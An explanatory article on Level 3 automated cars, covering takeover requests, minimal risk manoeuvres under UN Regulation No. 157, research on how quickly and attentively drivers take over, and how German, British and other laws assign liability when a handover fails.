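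An unsafe stop can also go unreported. According to GlobalAutoRegs' summary, SAE pointed out that a manufacturer must report when a car fails to reach the minimal risk condition, but not when it does so in an unsafe place, and that the regulation doesn't define an unsafe place. A stop just beyond a blind bend could therefore be recorded as a successful fallback.

In October 2026, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and ETSC proposed firmer rules for the handover, according to GlobalAutoRegs. The system would give stronger warnings when the driver isn't responding as expected, release control gradually as the driver takes over, and take it back if the car starts to behave unsafely. That would help a driver who looks up, grips the wheel and oversteers on a wet road. The proposals suggest that the approved text leaves these points unclear or unregulated. The United Kingdom separately listed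 open questions about the mitigated risk condition, including how to define it and what should happen after the car has stopped.

### How far the car travels

If the driver never responds, the distance from the request to a standstill is

*d* = *vt* + *v*²/(2*a*)

where *v* is the speed in metres per second, *t* is the wait before braking and *a* is the braking rate. At 130 km/h, or 36.1 metres per second, the car covers 361 metres in ten seconds and another 163 while braking at 4 metres per second squared.

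The table compares these distances with the shortest forward detection range that Regulation No. 157 lets a manufacturer declare for each top speed. The figure for 95 km/h is interpolated, as the regulation prescribes. The last two columns show what happens if the car slows steadily during the ten seconds instead of holding its speed.

| Speed at the request | Minimum forward range | Distance if speed is held | Slowing at 1 m/s² | Slowing at 2 m/s² |
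|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 km/h | 46 m | 201 m | 122 m | Stops after 8 s, normally not allowed |
| 95 km/h | 83 m | 351 m | 247 m | 169 m |
| 130 km/h | 150 m | 524 m | 396 m | 294 m |

A manufacturer's sensors may reach further than the minimum, but at 130 km/h they would need more than three times the minimum range to cover the whole sequence. The United Nations figures assume that the car brakes for an obstacle at 5 metres per second squared. Stopping from 130 km/h then takes 130 metres, which leaves the system about half a second to react. The minimum range is therefore enough for the car to stop itself, but far too short for it to hand control to the driver.

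At 130 km/h, the car reaches a fog bank 150 metres ahead in just over four seconds, about when it has to strengthen its first warning. It will then drive the remaining six seconds of the wait in fog. If the car detects the fog only on entering it, all 524 metres may be in fog.

Slowing gently during the wait, at 1 metre per second squared, takes the car from 130 to 94 km/h and shortens the distance by about a quarter. It also cuts kinetic energy almost in half before the stop begins. The regulation allows this and prohibits only an unnecessary standstill.

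### How much the time budget matters

A car that detects heavy rain only after driving into it keeps using a predictor that is weak in rain throughout the *time budget*, the time between the takeover request and the point where the driver must be in control.

The danger of a delay before the driver takes over depends on what the component is bad at. In the invented example of cut-ins in heavy rain, the car enters 90 showers totalling 30 hours, meets five cut-ins an hour and misses 2% of them. If it drove itself through all 30 hours, it would miss three. If the driver instead takes ten seconds to respond in each shower, the car drives itself in heavy rain for only a quarter of an hour, in which it meets 1.25 cut-ins and misses 0.025. In this example, handing over removes more than 99% of the missed cut-ins, even with the ten-second delay.

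The expected number of errors rises if the hazard itself triggers the takeover request. Suppose each of 90 requests comes as the car enters roadworks with temporary lane markings, and the lane detector misreads 2% of such sites. The time budget is the same as in the rain, but the car now meets the hazard during every handover, so the expected number of errors is 1.8, or 72 times as many.

Real showers fall between these cases. Traffic often slows abruptly when heavy rain begins, so the first ten seconds may contain more sudden braking and lane changes than an average ten seconds of rain. The calculation also assumes that the driver takes over within ten seconds, which needs to be checked against how drivers perform in practice.

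### Four ways to reduce the exposure

An earlier request lets the driver take over before the car reaches the bad conditions. At 130 km/h, the car needs at least 524 metres, or 19 seconds, of warning to complete the whole sequence before it gets there. Few conditions give that much warning, and spray from an overtaking lorry gives none. The car can't withdraw a request, so a wrong forecast still forces a handover.

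Reducing speed requires no forecast and shortens every distance in the table, but surrounding traffic limits how quickly the car can safely slow down. A car braking at 2 metres per second squared drops from 130 to 58 km/h in ten seconds, which may surprise the driver behind. Slowing more gradually is safer where traffic is fast and close.

A *second perception path*, a separate set of sensors and software, can keep the car safe while it waits for the driver to take over. It only needs to hold the lane, follow the vehicle ahead and brake for obstacles for about 20 seconds, which is a much smaller task than driving the whole journey. For glare, the second path should use radar, because a second camera network might miss the same obstacles as the first.

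UN Regulation No. 157 gives some support to this remedy. Under one clause, a single perception malfunction "without failure" should not lead to a hazardous event, and the manufacturer must show how its design achieves this. This is the closest the regulation comes to addressing a learned component that gives a wrong answer while working as designed. But the clause uses "should", which is weaker than the "shall" in most of the regulation, and it doesn't require any particular form of backup. Under the parallel global rules adopted in June 2026, the manufacturer's description of how a system responds to failures can include redundancy and diversity of systems, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

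An immediate controlled stop cuts the distance most. From 130 km/h, a car braking at 4 metres per second squared stops in 163 metres instead of 524. But Regulation No. 157 allows this only for severe failures. The restriction is sensible, because stopping immediately takes away the driver's chance to take over and may leave the car standing in traffic over a shower that she could easily have driven through.

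For heavy rain, a sensible manufacturer would combine the first three remedies. The car would slow down at the first sign of trouble, rely more on the sensors that rain affects least, and request a takeover as early as its information allows. It should stop immediately only if the second path is also failing or nothing on board can follow the road reliably for another ten seconds.

### Stopping in a live lane

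Where the car stops matters as much as how quickly it stops. ISO's standard for minimal risk manoeuvres at Levels 3 to 5 (ISO, 2024) distinguishes stops in a traffic lane from stops on the shoulder. The two simplest types are a *straight stop* and an *in-lane stop*.

If a straight stop means that the car brakes without following the lane, as its name suggests, it suits only a straight road. On a bend with a radius of 1,000 metres, a car that brakes in a straight line from 95 km/h drifts almost four metres sideways, about the width of a lane, over its 87 metres of braking. When the car can't detect the lane markings, Regulation No. 157 instead requires it to follow a suitable path that takes account of the road and the surrounding traffic, which again depends on perception.

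A car stopped in its lane is more dangerous on a fast road than in a traffic jam, because approaching drivers don't expect it. Conditions that affect the car's camera often affect those drivers too. For example, a driver approaching at 100 km/h in fog sees the stopped car from 100 metres away, takes 1.5 seconds to react and brakes at 5 metres per second squared on the wet road. She needs 119 metres to stop, so she hits the car at about 49 km/h. At 80 km/h, she would stop after 83 metres. The hazard lights may help her see the car sooner, but the minimal risk manoeuvre still moves some of the risk from the people in the car to the people behind it.

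It seems partly for this reason that Regulation No. 157 permits a top speed above 60 km/h only if the car can change lanes during a minimal risk manoeuvre. The car must change lanes to reach a safer stopping place if the lane change itself reduces the risk. Normally it waits at least three seconds after the manoeuvre begins, and it signals with its indicators instead of the hazard lights. If the hard shoulder is too narrow, the car may stop across the marking.

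Slowing down can make the lane change harder. Suppose the car has to cross a slower lane to reach the shoulder on a road with a 130 km/h limit, and its rear sensors detect no vehicle. Under the regulation, it must assume that a vehicle travelling at 160 km/h is just beyond their range. The car must aim not to make that vehicle brake at more than 3.7 metres per second squared, or let it come closer than the distance the car itself travels in half a second. If the car has signalled properly, it needs a clear view of about 51 metres behind it at 100 km/h, and about 113 metres at 60 km/h. If it brakes before looking for a gap, its sensors may therefore no longer reach far enough, particularly in spray. Moving from the slowest lane onto the shoulder is much easier, because the car only has to assume that an unseen vehicle there is travelling at no more than 80 km/h.

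After the stop, the car stays stopped until someone moves it manually, and the driver can't switch the system on again until she has restarted the car. A driver who was only ignoring the warnings can drive away within seconds. If the driver is unconscious, the car may stand in the lane for much longer. In traffic of 1,200 vehicles an hour, 200 drivers will have to avoid it in the first ten minutes.

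## How well drivers take over in practice

A driver may switch off a Level 3 system within three seconds of a takeover request and still not know what is in the next lane. Researchers therefore distinguish between *takeover time*, the time from the request to the driver's first deliberate input, and *takeover quality*, how safely the driver then drives and how well they understand the surrounding traffic.

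*Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) reviews 100 articles on the subject. Studies usually define the driver's first deliberate input as turning the steering wheel more than 2 degrees or pressing the brake pedal beyond 10% of its travel. Some researchers measure takeover time only until the driver's hands reach the wheel. That movement is closer to a reflex and takes about the same time in very different situations, so its timing indicates little about whether the driver is ready.

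Takeover quality is harder to measure. The review lists 38 indicators and finds no agreed standard among them. A common one is the shortest *time to collision* during the takeover, meaning the time left before a crash if nobody changes speed or course. A driver can keep that figure high by braking sharply, which may be unpleasant for her and dangerous for the car behind.

### Two or three seconds on average

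In a 2019 meta-analysis, Zhang and colleagues pooled 520 takeover cases from 129 studies. The average takeover time was 2.72 seconds, but the means of individual studies ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. *How should drivers’ use of Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) be assessed?* (Bazilinskyy, Heikoop and colleagues, 2026) summarises findings that drivers responded faster in urgent situations, when they weren't holding a device, and when the request combined a visual signal with sound or vibration. Drivers with more time available took longer to respond but generally performed better, so a long takeover time can reflect a more careful response.

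Gold and colleagues tested time pressure in a driving simulator in 2013. At 120 km/h, drivers with a time budget of five seconds took over after 2.10 seconds on average, and drivers with seven seconds took over after 2.89. The results supported a budget of at least seven seconds, but even with seven seconds, drivers had a poor grasp of the traffic.

Later experiments commonly gave drivers seven seconds to take over. Eriksson and Stanton reported in 2017 that this might be too short for most drivers in real takeovers. They judged takeovers partly by how steadily drivers steered and kept their lane. They also found that most drivers respond fairly quickly, but a minority take much longer.

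Liang and colleagues calculate an average takeover time of 2.65 seconds, and a further margin of 6 seconds before the car reaches its limit, from ten studies that recommended a time budget. The total of 8.65 seconds is slightly less than the ten seconds UN Regulation No. 157 requires the car to wait before starting its minimal risk manoeuvre, so ten seconds looks sufficient on these averages.

The review proposes that outcomes improve as the time budget grows, reach a peak and then slowly decline, partly because drivers may dismiss a very early request as a false alarm. This hypothesis is drawn from many dissimilar studies, and where the peak falls probably varies. In one study the researchers considered ten seconds acceptable, while in another, older drivers preferred 45 seconds to 15.

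### Attention returns later than the hands

*Driver Visual Attention Before and After Take-Over Requests During Automated Driving* (Pipkorn, Dozza and Tivesten, 2024) reports where 30 drivers looked on public roads in Gothenburg. The automation was simulated. A researcher in the back seat drove the car with a second steering wheel and pedals, while the participant in front believed an automated system was driving and the researcher was only supervising it.

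Each participant had four automated drives of four to six minutes and could read or use a phone. After a takeover request, they had six seconds to switch off the automation by pressing two buttons on the steering wheel. The researchers compared the share of time participants spent looking at the road ahead.

| Period | Share of gaze on the road ahead |
|---|---|
| Manual driving, for comparison | 75% |
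| Last 30 seconds of automated driving | 41% |
| One second after the request | 8% |
| First six seconds after the request | 34% |
| 15 to 30 seconds after the request | 71% |

After a takeover request, drivers first looked away from the road to read the message on the instrument display. In three-quarters of cases, they looked at the display at least twice in the first six seconds. Their attention to the road took about 15 seconds to reach the level of manual driving.

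That figure is approximate, since the researchers chose the 15-second boundary by looking at the average gaze pattern. All the participants worked for Volvo Cars, though none developed automated driving, and the researcher in the back may have made them feel safer than they would have alone. The display also matters. A message projected onto the windscreen might keep drivers' eyes closer to the road, but they could still focus on the message and miss the traffic beyond it.

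Even so, the result weakens the case for giving drivers ten seconds to respond. If a driver takes over after 2.7 seconds but isn't fully attentive until 15 seconds, she drives for 12.3 seconds without full attention, covering 444 metres at 130 km/h. A car that waits longer for her response would not shorten this period, because she has already switched the system off.

*The driver response process in assisted and automated driving* (Pipkorn, 2022) reports that everyone in the Gothenburg study switched off the automation within ten seconds, but 5% did so without first glancing ahead. The drivers switched it off with a pair of buttons, and Regulation No. 157 requires no gaze check when a driver uses the dedicated off switch. Ten seconds is therefore long enough for most people to respond, but it doesn't ensure that they have looked at the road. The car could wait for the driver to look at the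 road before it gives up control.

### The slowest drivers

The Department for Transport's *Regaining Situational Awareness as a User in Charge* (2025) describes a UK simulator study that had more varied participants and gave them up to 30 seconds to respond. The 87 participants, 63 at University College London and 24 at Loughborough University, took over on a motorway either before roadworks or as congestion cleared. Average takeover times were mostly between three and five seconds, but individual times ranged from 0.70 to 24.40 seconds.

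In the UCL results for a game on a handheld phone, the mean takeover time was 4.58 seconds, with a standard deviation of 3.18 seconds, so some takeovers were much slower than average. A lognormal distribution, a standard skewed curve, with the same mean and standard deviation has a median of 3.76 seconds, very close to the measured 3.74. On this curve, 16% of takeovers last more than seven seconds, 6% more than ten, and 1% more than sixteen.

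These percentages are estimates from a fitted curve, but they show why a manufacturer can't base a time budget on the mean. If a fleet issues 10,000 takeover requests to drivers playing such a game, about 600 will still be unanswered after ten seconds. Regulation No. 157 allows a car to begin stopping then, so a late response doesn't have to end in a crash, but it may leave the car stationary on a motorway.

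Long responses also tended to come from the same participants, whatever they had been doing, so the risk varies between drivers. In the earlier example of a commuter who meets 90 heavy showers in 1,000 hours, a 6% rate would give about five late responses on average, but one commuter might have none and another might have twenty. A design that works for the average driver could therefore regularly fail a slower one.

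A few drivers with no other activity still took as long as 15 seconds to take control, perhaps because they were looking around first. A car that measures only the delay can't distinguish them from drivers who haven't noticed the request.

### What makes a takeover worse

The UK researchers also recorded whether people fully stopped an activity and put it away when they took over.

| Activity | Mean takeover time, UCL | Mean takeover time, Loughborough | Fully put away, UCL | Fully put away, Loughborough |
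|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, before roadworks | 3.12 s | 3.58 s | | |
| Drinking water | 3.11 s | 3.87 s | 88% | 88% |
| Film on a phone in a cradle | 4.28 s | 4.57 s | 16% | 44% |
| Magazine | 4.33 s | 4.50 s | Over 90% | Over 90% |
| Word search or sudoku | 4.43 s | 4.67 s | 80% | 83% |
| Game on a handheld phone | 4.58 s | 5.25 s | 12% | 83% |

The magazine and the film delayed takeover by similar amounts, but people usually put the magazine down and often left the film running. Some put a phone on the passenger seat with the game's music still playing, then glanced back at it or tried to turn it off while driving. Takeover times alone don't show this. The gap between 12% and 83% for the handheld game is so wide that differences between the two sites, such as how people regained control, may explain part of it. Loughborough participants had to say "Ready to drive" before a researcher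 gave them control.

Participants at both sites rarely checked their mirrors after a takeover request. They looked mainly at the road and the speedometer, which may be enough when they only need to slow down for roadworks but prepares them poorly for changing lanes.

An absorbing task can also leave a driver with less mental capacity for the takeover. *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving* (Liang, Kästle and colleagues, 2025) reports a simulator experiment with 57 drivers and 466 takeovers, which varied the traffic and the difficulty of memory tasks. Drivers who were more aware of the situation responded faster, but takeover quality depended more on *spare capacity*, the difference between what a driver can handle and what the situation demands. A driver who responds quickly can therefore still take over badly in difficult traffic.

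Dense traffic slows the response as well. In a study by Körber and colleagues, young drivers with no other task took 2.58 seconds to respond in light traffic and 3.52 seconds in heavy traffic. Older drivers took 2.41 and 3.41 seconds, so age made little difference. In another experiment, in which drivers had been reading, older people averaged 4.33 seconds and younger people 3.61. Zhang and colleagues found no consistent effect of age across the wider literature, so manufacturers have little reason to set different time budgets by age.

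Drowsiness is a more plausible danger than age, because it dulls the senses and slows movement. Most of these experiments were unlikely to make drivers drowsy, because the automated drives lasted less than a minute in the experiment with 57 drivers, two to four minutes in the UK study and about five in Gothenburg. A commuter may spend an hour in a jam after a bad night's sleep, so drivers on some real trips will probably be less alert than those in these studies.

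Bad weather can both trigger a takeover request and make the takeover harder. Suppose the request comes seven seconds before the car would reach a stationary obstacle, as in many simulator studies, and the car holds 120 km/h until the driver brakes. On a dry road that allows braking at 8 metres per second squared, the driver must start braking within 4.9 seconds to stop in time. On a wet road that allows only 5 metres per second squared, the limit is 3.7 seconds. By the curve fitted to the UCL phone results, about a third of drivers would brake too late on the dry road and half on the wet road.

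Drivers who can see an obstacle would respond faster than those shares suggest, and a car that complies with Regulation No. 157 would brake by itself. But rain also hides the obstacle and adds to the demands on the driver, so a takeover time measured on a dry simulated road can't be assumed to apply in heavy rain.

The situation a driver faces after a takeover request may matter more to the takeover than what the driver was doing before it. In *When Context Dominates*, Azimi, Hakiminejad and colleagues (2026) had people take over from a semi-automated car in a simulator, either for a pedestrian or for a crash scene. Responses to pedestrians were longer and more variable than responses to the crash scene. Conversation and memory tasks had smaller effects on how people controlled the car, so banning phones would leave much of the difficulty in place.

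### From the simulator to the road

Simulators let researchers test dangerous situations safely, but participants know they are not in danger. A fixed simulator lacks the forces that help drivers judge how hard they are braking or steering. Participants also expect takeover requests. In the experiment with 57 drivers, each driver received nine requests and was instructed to take over immediately. Bazilinskyy and colleagues cite on-road research that found faster responses than in simulators, and other studies in which people became quicker over several rides.

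Drivers also made fewer serious errors in real cars in Pipkorn's experiments. On a test track, a vehicle in front changed lanes and revealed a stationary object. Drivers had received the takeover request either 18 or 9 seconds before they would have reached the object, and none crashed. In another test, 17 drivers took over before a simulated roadworks zone, and none hit a cone. They drove about as well as when they had driven manually throughout.

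The realistic setting may explain part of the difference, and so may the timing of the takeover request. In many earlier simulator studies, the request came when the hazard appeared. A driver who had been reading had to put down her magazine, take the wheel and avoid a crash within a few seconds, while the manual driver she was compared with already had her hands on the wheel. On the test track, drivers had put aside their other activity and taken the wheel before the hazard appeared.

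Pipkorn's results are good evidence that a timely request helps, but she tested too few drivers to show that failures are rare. Even if all 30 drivers in a sample respond within ten seconds, the true failure rate could be almost 10% at the usual 95% confidence level. In the earlier calculation, handing over in rain was worthwhile only if fewer than one takeover in 30 went wrong, which a sample of this size can't confirm. The participants in her track experiments were also Volvo employees, and many buyers will be older, less confident with technology or more tired.

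### Requests that adapt to the driver

If drivers differ so much, the car could give some of them more time. Liang and colleagues propose that it should predict how long the driver will need and add a safety margin:

time budget = predicted takeover time + buffer

A driver who is looking up with empty hands might need three seconds to take over, and one with a laptop on her knees might need seven. With a six-second buffer, the car would issue the request nine seconds before its limit for the first driver and 13 seconds before it for the second. The buffer also allows for errors in the prediction. If the driver with the laptop takes ten seconds, she still has three left.

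Predictions of how long a driver will need to take over can use traffic data, sensors in the steering wheel and pedals, and the driver camera. The camera gives strong clues about this delay, but low sun can impair it just when the car has to decide how much time to give the driver.

Tests so far support earlier takeover requests better than individually timed ones. In Pipkorn's track experiment, drivers who received the request 18 seconds ahead generally started braking sooner than those who received it nine seconds ahead, and sometimes braked before the object was visible. In the simulator experiment in *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (2025), every request came seven seconds before a crash scene. Engineers can use such data to predict takeover times, but because every driver had the same time budget, the experiment can't show that varying it improves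 takeovers.

Adaptation also depends on how early a car detects a problem. The car can give a slow driver more time if it has data on roadworks two kilometres ahead, but not if it detects heavy rain only on entering it.

### When no request comes

Most experiments on silent failures involve Level 2, where drivers are supposed to supervise. In one of Pipkorn's track experiments, 76 people supervised a highly reliable assisted system for 30 minutes before the car ahead moved aside to reveal an object that their own car would not avoid. Some of them crashed, even though they had been looking at the road. Nearly all the participants showed surprise, but those who crashed reacted late or never took the wheel, and all of them had reported high trust in the system. Requiring drivers to keep their hands on the wheel didn't make them steer earlier.

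When Pipkorn repeated the same scenario with a system that issued a takeover request, nobody crashed. Drivers who had been free to look away but received a warning did better than drivers who had been supervising the car without one. The supervising drivers appear to have seen the object but expected the car to deal with it.

General warnings about the technology may help drivers take over, but they also make a test less like Level 3 use, where customers are told they may stop watching. In every automated trial in *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026), the car drove towards a motorcycle without issuing a takeover request. The researchers had told participants that the system was still in development and might cause collisions through false detections.

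A Level 3 driver is less likely to catch a silent failure than a driver who has to supervise the system. In a Gothenburg study, the typical driver looked at the road for about 41% of the time the automation was on, and one driver looked away for about five minutes without a break.

### Showing what the car has detected

A display could make some silent failures visible. *From Awareness to Intent* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 48 drivers in a Level 2 simulator. One group had no additional display. The others saw coloured boxes around the objects the car had detected, a green line for its planned path, or both, projected onto the view ahead. During a failure, the car issued no takeover request, but a pedestrian might have no box around them, or the green line might run straight through them.

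The boxes improved drivers' awareness of the situation the most, and the planned path improved their trust the most. The analysis suggests that the displays helped people take over mainly by making them more aware. Each type of display had only 12 people if the groups were equal, with a further split between day and night, so the study can't settle which design is best. Its drivers were also all 42 or younger and already knew driver assistance systems.

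A box missing from the display helps only a driver who is comparing the display with the road. Drivers should already be doing this at Level 2, but a Level 3 manufacturer can't rely on them to do it.

An *uncertainty display*, which shows how confident the system is, is less demanding for drivers because they need to look up only when confidence falls. Wang and colleagues left numerical confidence scores off their boxes to avoid overloading drivers, so their results don't show whether such a display works. It would also give no warning when the predictor is confident but wrong, or when the detector has missed a vehicle.

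How often the display changes largely determines whether drivers go back to monitoring the road. The earlier example monitor flagged 882 minutes in 1,000 hours, including 285 of the 300 minutes when the predictor was unreliable. A driver who looked up during every flagged minute would spend about 1.5% of her time watching the road. She would be better prepared for a takeover request in most of the unreliable minutes and could read for the rest of the trip. If the display showed uncertainty throughout every winter journey, she would either watch the road the whole time or learn to ignore the display.

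Some drivers will keep monitoring regardless of what the display shows. Bazilinskyy and colleagues put eight professional driving assessors in a simulated Level 3 car in real traffic jams. The assessors generally kept monitoring even though they could look away, and they wanted to know the reason for takeover requests. They were experts thinking aloud on a short trip, so ordinary owners may soon behave differently. In a simulator study by Metz and colleagues, participants came to trust the automation more and look at the road less over six sessions. Voluntary monitoring is therefore likely to decline as drivers get used to the car.

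An uncertainty display is a reasonable way to help drivers stay ready to take over, as long as the system remains safe when they ignore it. A short explanation such as "heavy rain ahead" would probably help more than a percentage, because drivers would know what to look for.

### Is handing over inherently unsafe?

Bainbridge argued in 1983, well before Level 3 cars existed, that automation can leave people less able to take back a task when they need to. In a Level 3 car, the concern is that the driver loses touch with the traffic while driving is easy and then has to take control when it becomes difficult. A better alarm speeds up the driver's response, but the driver still has to work out what is happening.

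The Gothenburg gaze data and the silent-failure experiments support that concern. Pipkorn's track results are evidence against the stronger claim that a safe handover is impossible, because drivers managed well when they had time to prepare before the hazard appeared. Handover looks most dangerous when the takeover request and the hazard arrive together, as when a car detects bad lane markings only on reaching them.

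Supporters of Level 3 can reply that the car doesn't need the driver to take over if it can perform a good minimal risk manoeuvre. If the driver is asleep, confused or slow, the car keeps control and brings itself to a safe stop. The driver's response then affects convenience more than safety, and a 24-second takeover is no longer a disaster.

The minimal risk manoeuvre is a strong safeguard when drivers respond late, but a much weaker one when they respond too soon. A driver who switches the system off after two seconds without looking up ends the car's responsibility before the manoeuvre can begin. To prevent this, the car would have to check that she is attentive before it releases control, however she takes over, and keep driving or stop safely if she isn't. Pipkorn suggests using the driver monitor to prevent people from switching off the automation before they have looked ahead.

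The reply also holds only if the car can stop safely in the conditions that led to the takeover request. Heavy rain, for example, may have degraded the perception the car needs to reach the hard shoulder. The human-factors objection applies less as the car becomes more reliable at reaching a safe place without its driver, and a car that could do so everywhere in its ODD would be Level 4.

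## The driver's legal duties and who is liable

When a takeover fails and someone is hurt, the driver may face a criminal charge, a claim for damages or both. UN regulations cover the car's approval and leave the driver's duties to national law, which varies widely. Criminal and civil liability for the same crash can also differ, so the car's insurer may have to pay even if the driver committed no offence.

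### Germany: on request, or when it is obvious

Germany added Level 3 to its Road Traffic Act, the *Straßenverkehrsgesetz (StVG)* (Bundesministerium der Justiz, 1909), in 2017. Under section 1b, the driver may turn away from the traffic and the controls while the system drives, but she must stay *wahrnehmungsbereit* (ready to perceive) so that she can take over at any time. She must take over without delay when the system asks her to, or when she recognises, or should recognise from obvious circumstances, that the conditions for using the feature as intended no longer hold.

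Germany's "obvious circumstances" clause goes further than SAE's definition, because it may also require the driver to notice that the car has left its operational design domain (ODD). If the manufacturer has excluded heavy rain from the ODD, the sound of rain on the roof could make this obvious enough. A detector's loss of accuracy in light spray wouldn't be obvious, because the driver would have to watch the road to notice it.

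"Without delay" means without culpable hesitation, which courts judge case by case, according to the German government's evaluation of the law, *Bericht über die Ergebnisse der Evaluation der Regelungen zum automatisierten Fahren* (2021). A typical response of a few seconds would be hard to call culpable, but finishing an email first could be.

Under section 1a, the person who switches the feature on remains the legal driver even while the system steers. Looking away does not in itself make her negligent, as long as the feature meets the act's technical conditions and she uses it as intended. The act doesn't list permitted activities, so it is less clear how her right to turn away fits with Germany's separate ban on drivers holding phones. Swiss law is stricter. A driver there may not do anything that could delay her takeover, according to *FAQ Rechtliches automatisiertes Fahren* (2025) from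 BFU, the Swiss accident-prevention body.

A German government bill, the Bundesregierung's *Entwurf eines Fünften Gesetzes zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und anderer straßenverkehrsrechtlicher Vorschriften* (2026), replaced "highly or fully automated" with "automated" in both sections but did not change the driver's duties. According to *Points trading banned* (Denner, 2026), the amending law was due to take effect on 1 July 2026.

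Civil law protects the injured person first. The vehicle's *keeper*, usually its owner, is liable for damage from its operation even without fault. Force majeure is an exception, but a fault in the automation generally doesn't qualify, according to *Autonomes Fahren* (Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages, 2026), a paper by the German parliament's research service. The driver is also liable unless she proves she took proper care. An injured person can claim directly from the motor insurer without waiting for experts to determine whether the driver or the predictor made the mistake. If the automated feature caused the harm, the act caps strict liability for deaths and injuries at €10 million per event, twice the usual limit.

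### Britain: the user-in-charge

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 takes a different approach. Part 2 of the act, *Criminal liability for vehicle use* (2024), defines the *user-in-charge* as the person in the seat who is in a position to control the car but isn't controlling it while an authorised feature is engaged. She commits no offence arising from the way the car drives. According to the law firm SHMA's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 one year on*, the company behind the feature, the *authorised self-driving entity*, is responsible for the car's driving instead. The regulator can fine the company or suspend the authorisation.

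The immunity covers little beyond how the car is driven. It doesn't cover unpaid tolls or the user-in-charge's own condition, so she can still commit an offence if she is drunk. Other traffic laws apply to her as they would to a driver, unless ministers change them by regulation. Reading email on a hand-held phone may therefore still be an offence, although the Highway Code has allowed users of self-driving features to watch a built-in screen since 2022. If she climbs into the back and leaves nobody in a position to take control, she commits a new offence with a maximum sentence of two years, or life if the car kills someone.

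Her immunity normally ends when the *transition period* runs out. This is the time she is allowed to respond to a *transition demand* from the car, the act's term for a takeover request. If she takes over earlier, she keeps some protection from the consequences of what the car did before that, provided her own driving afterwards meets the standard of a careful and competent driver in the circumstances.

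These rules probably don't protect anyone yet. A copy of the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* from August 2024 marks the user-in-charge definition as not in force, and in June 2025 the government announced plans to implement the whole act in the second half of 2027. Civil claims come under the *Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018*, which makes the insurer pay when a car causes an accident while driving itself. The insurer can try to recover the money from whoever was responsible, including the manufacturer.

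### Japan, California and Florida

Japan has allowed Level 3 cars on public roads since April 2020, as the German federal government noted in its evaluation. Japan's Road Traffic Act forbids drivers to use the Level 3 feature outside its conditions of use. The Act lifts the ban on holding a phone or watching a screen only while those conditions are met and the driver can immediately recognise that they have ended and take control.

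American states write their own traffic rules. In Florida, the automated driving system counts as the operator while it is engaged, even with a person in the car. This rule is in the traffic code, so it doesn't settle who pays for a crash. California's Vehicle Code instead treats the person in the driver's seat as the operator. The state's deployment rules, adopted in 2018, require manufacturers to identify common conditions in which the car can't drive itself reliably, such as snow, fog and wet roads. A manufacturer that knows its predictor is unreliable in rain would have difficulty leaving that out of its application.

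### Four cases

The table below shows who would probably be liable in four situations. The German column covers only the driver, because the keeper and the insurer will usually have to pay the injured person whether or not the driver is liable.

| What happens | German driver | British user-in-charge, once the act applies | Manufacturer |
|---|---|---|---|
| She ignores a request | At fault | Immune until the transition period ends | Liable if the car then fails to stop as it should |
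| The request comes too late | Probably not at fault if she responds promptly | Probably immune | Probably liable |
| The system fails silently in rain that was a known problem | At fault only if rain was excluded and the exit was obvious | Immune | Probably liable |
| She switches the system on outside its limits | Probably at fault | Immune unless she tampered with the car | Possibly liable for not blocking it |

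If the commuter hears the request and finishes her email instead of taking over, she has breached section 1b and has little defence under German law. If someone is hurt, she could be prosecuted for negligent injury. The manufacturer may also be at fault. UN Regulation No. 157 requires the car to stop if nobody responds, so if it keeps going and hits a van 20 seconds after the request, both the driver and the car have failed. A court would have to divide the responsibility, and an insurer that has paid the victim could seek part of the money from the manufacturer.

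In Britain, the commuter would lose her immunity at the end of the transition period. She would get it back if the harm resulted from the car's breach of a transition requirement, apparently the requirement to deal safely with a user who hasn't taken over. To claim immunity because the transition period hadn't ended, she must prove that it hadn't and that she was the user-in-charge. If she relies on the car's breach instead, she needs only enough evidence to raise the issue, and the prosecution must then disprove the breach beyond reasonable doubt.

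The British rules are also unclear about the user-in-charge's liability after the car has stopped in a live lane. The immunity doesn't cover an offence arising from the car's position if the user-in-charge "voluntarily departs" from the car. On a motorway, getting out and moving behind the barrier is often safest. A court could decide that someone who gets out to escape danger hasn't left voluntarily, but the Act doesn't settle the question.

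The case against the driver is weaker when the takeover request comes late. At 100 km/h, a car that requests a takeover two seconds before reaching a stationary van is 56 metres away from it. Drivers need longer than that on average, so a typical driver would not have taken control before the car hit the van. German law requires the system to request a takeover with "sufficient" time to spare but doesn't specify how much. Germany's consumer federation, vzbv, criticised this gap in *Rechtssicher Fahren mit automatisierten Fahrzeugen* (2017), when the law was still a draft. The ten-second wait in Regulation No. 157 is a reasonable benchmark for courts, but it is a requirement for the car and doesn't define when a driver is negligent.

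In Britain, the transition period can end the driver's immunity only if the car issued its demand to take over in accordance with its authorisation requirements. On a plain reading, a demand that breaches them by coming too late doesn't start the transition period. If a driver takes the wheel and still hits a van, the question is whether a careful and competent driver could have done better in the same circumstances. Those circumstances presumably include having looked up from a phone a second earlier, though no court has yet decided this.

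In the silent failure, the commuter is reading in heavy rain when another car cuts in. The predictor misses the cut-in, the car issues no takeover request, and the two cars collide. If rain is inside the ODD, the German driver has done nothing wrong, because she had no request and no obvious sign that the conditions for use had ended. If rain is outside the ODD but the car failed to detect it, she may have had to take over, depending on whether she ought to have noticed the rain and known that it mattered. A driver can easily recognise a cloudburst as heavy rain, but she can't tell by looking whether rain has passed a limit of eight millimetres an hour.

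The British user-in-charge would be immune in either case. Leaving the authorised conditions removes her immunity only if she deliberately interfered with the car's equipment to keep the feature on, or knew that someone else had. The act also makes it an offence to use an automated vehicle in a dangerous state, but this depends on whether the danger from the vehicle's own state was obvious when she engaged the feature. Ice that covered the sensors before the journey might qualify, but rain that began after she engaged the feature would not.

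If a driver uses an automated feature where it isn't meant to be used, liability depends on how she activated it. German law allows drivers to use such a feature only as intended, and the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages give the example of misusing a motorway system on a country road. A driver who does this loses the permission to turn her attention away from traffic and will have difficulty showing that she took proper care. But German law also requires the car to alert the driver to misuse, and Regulation No. 157 allows activation only in suitable conditions. If the feature switched on without a warning, the manufacturer has to explain why.

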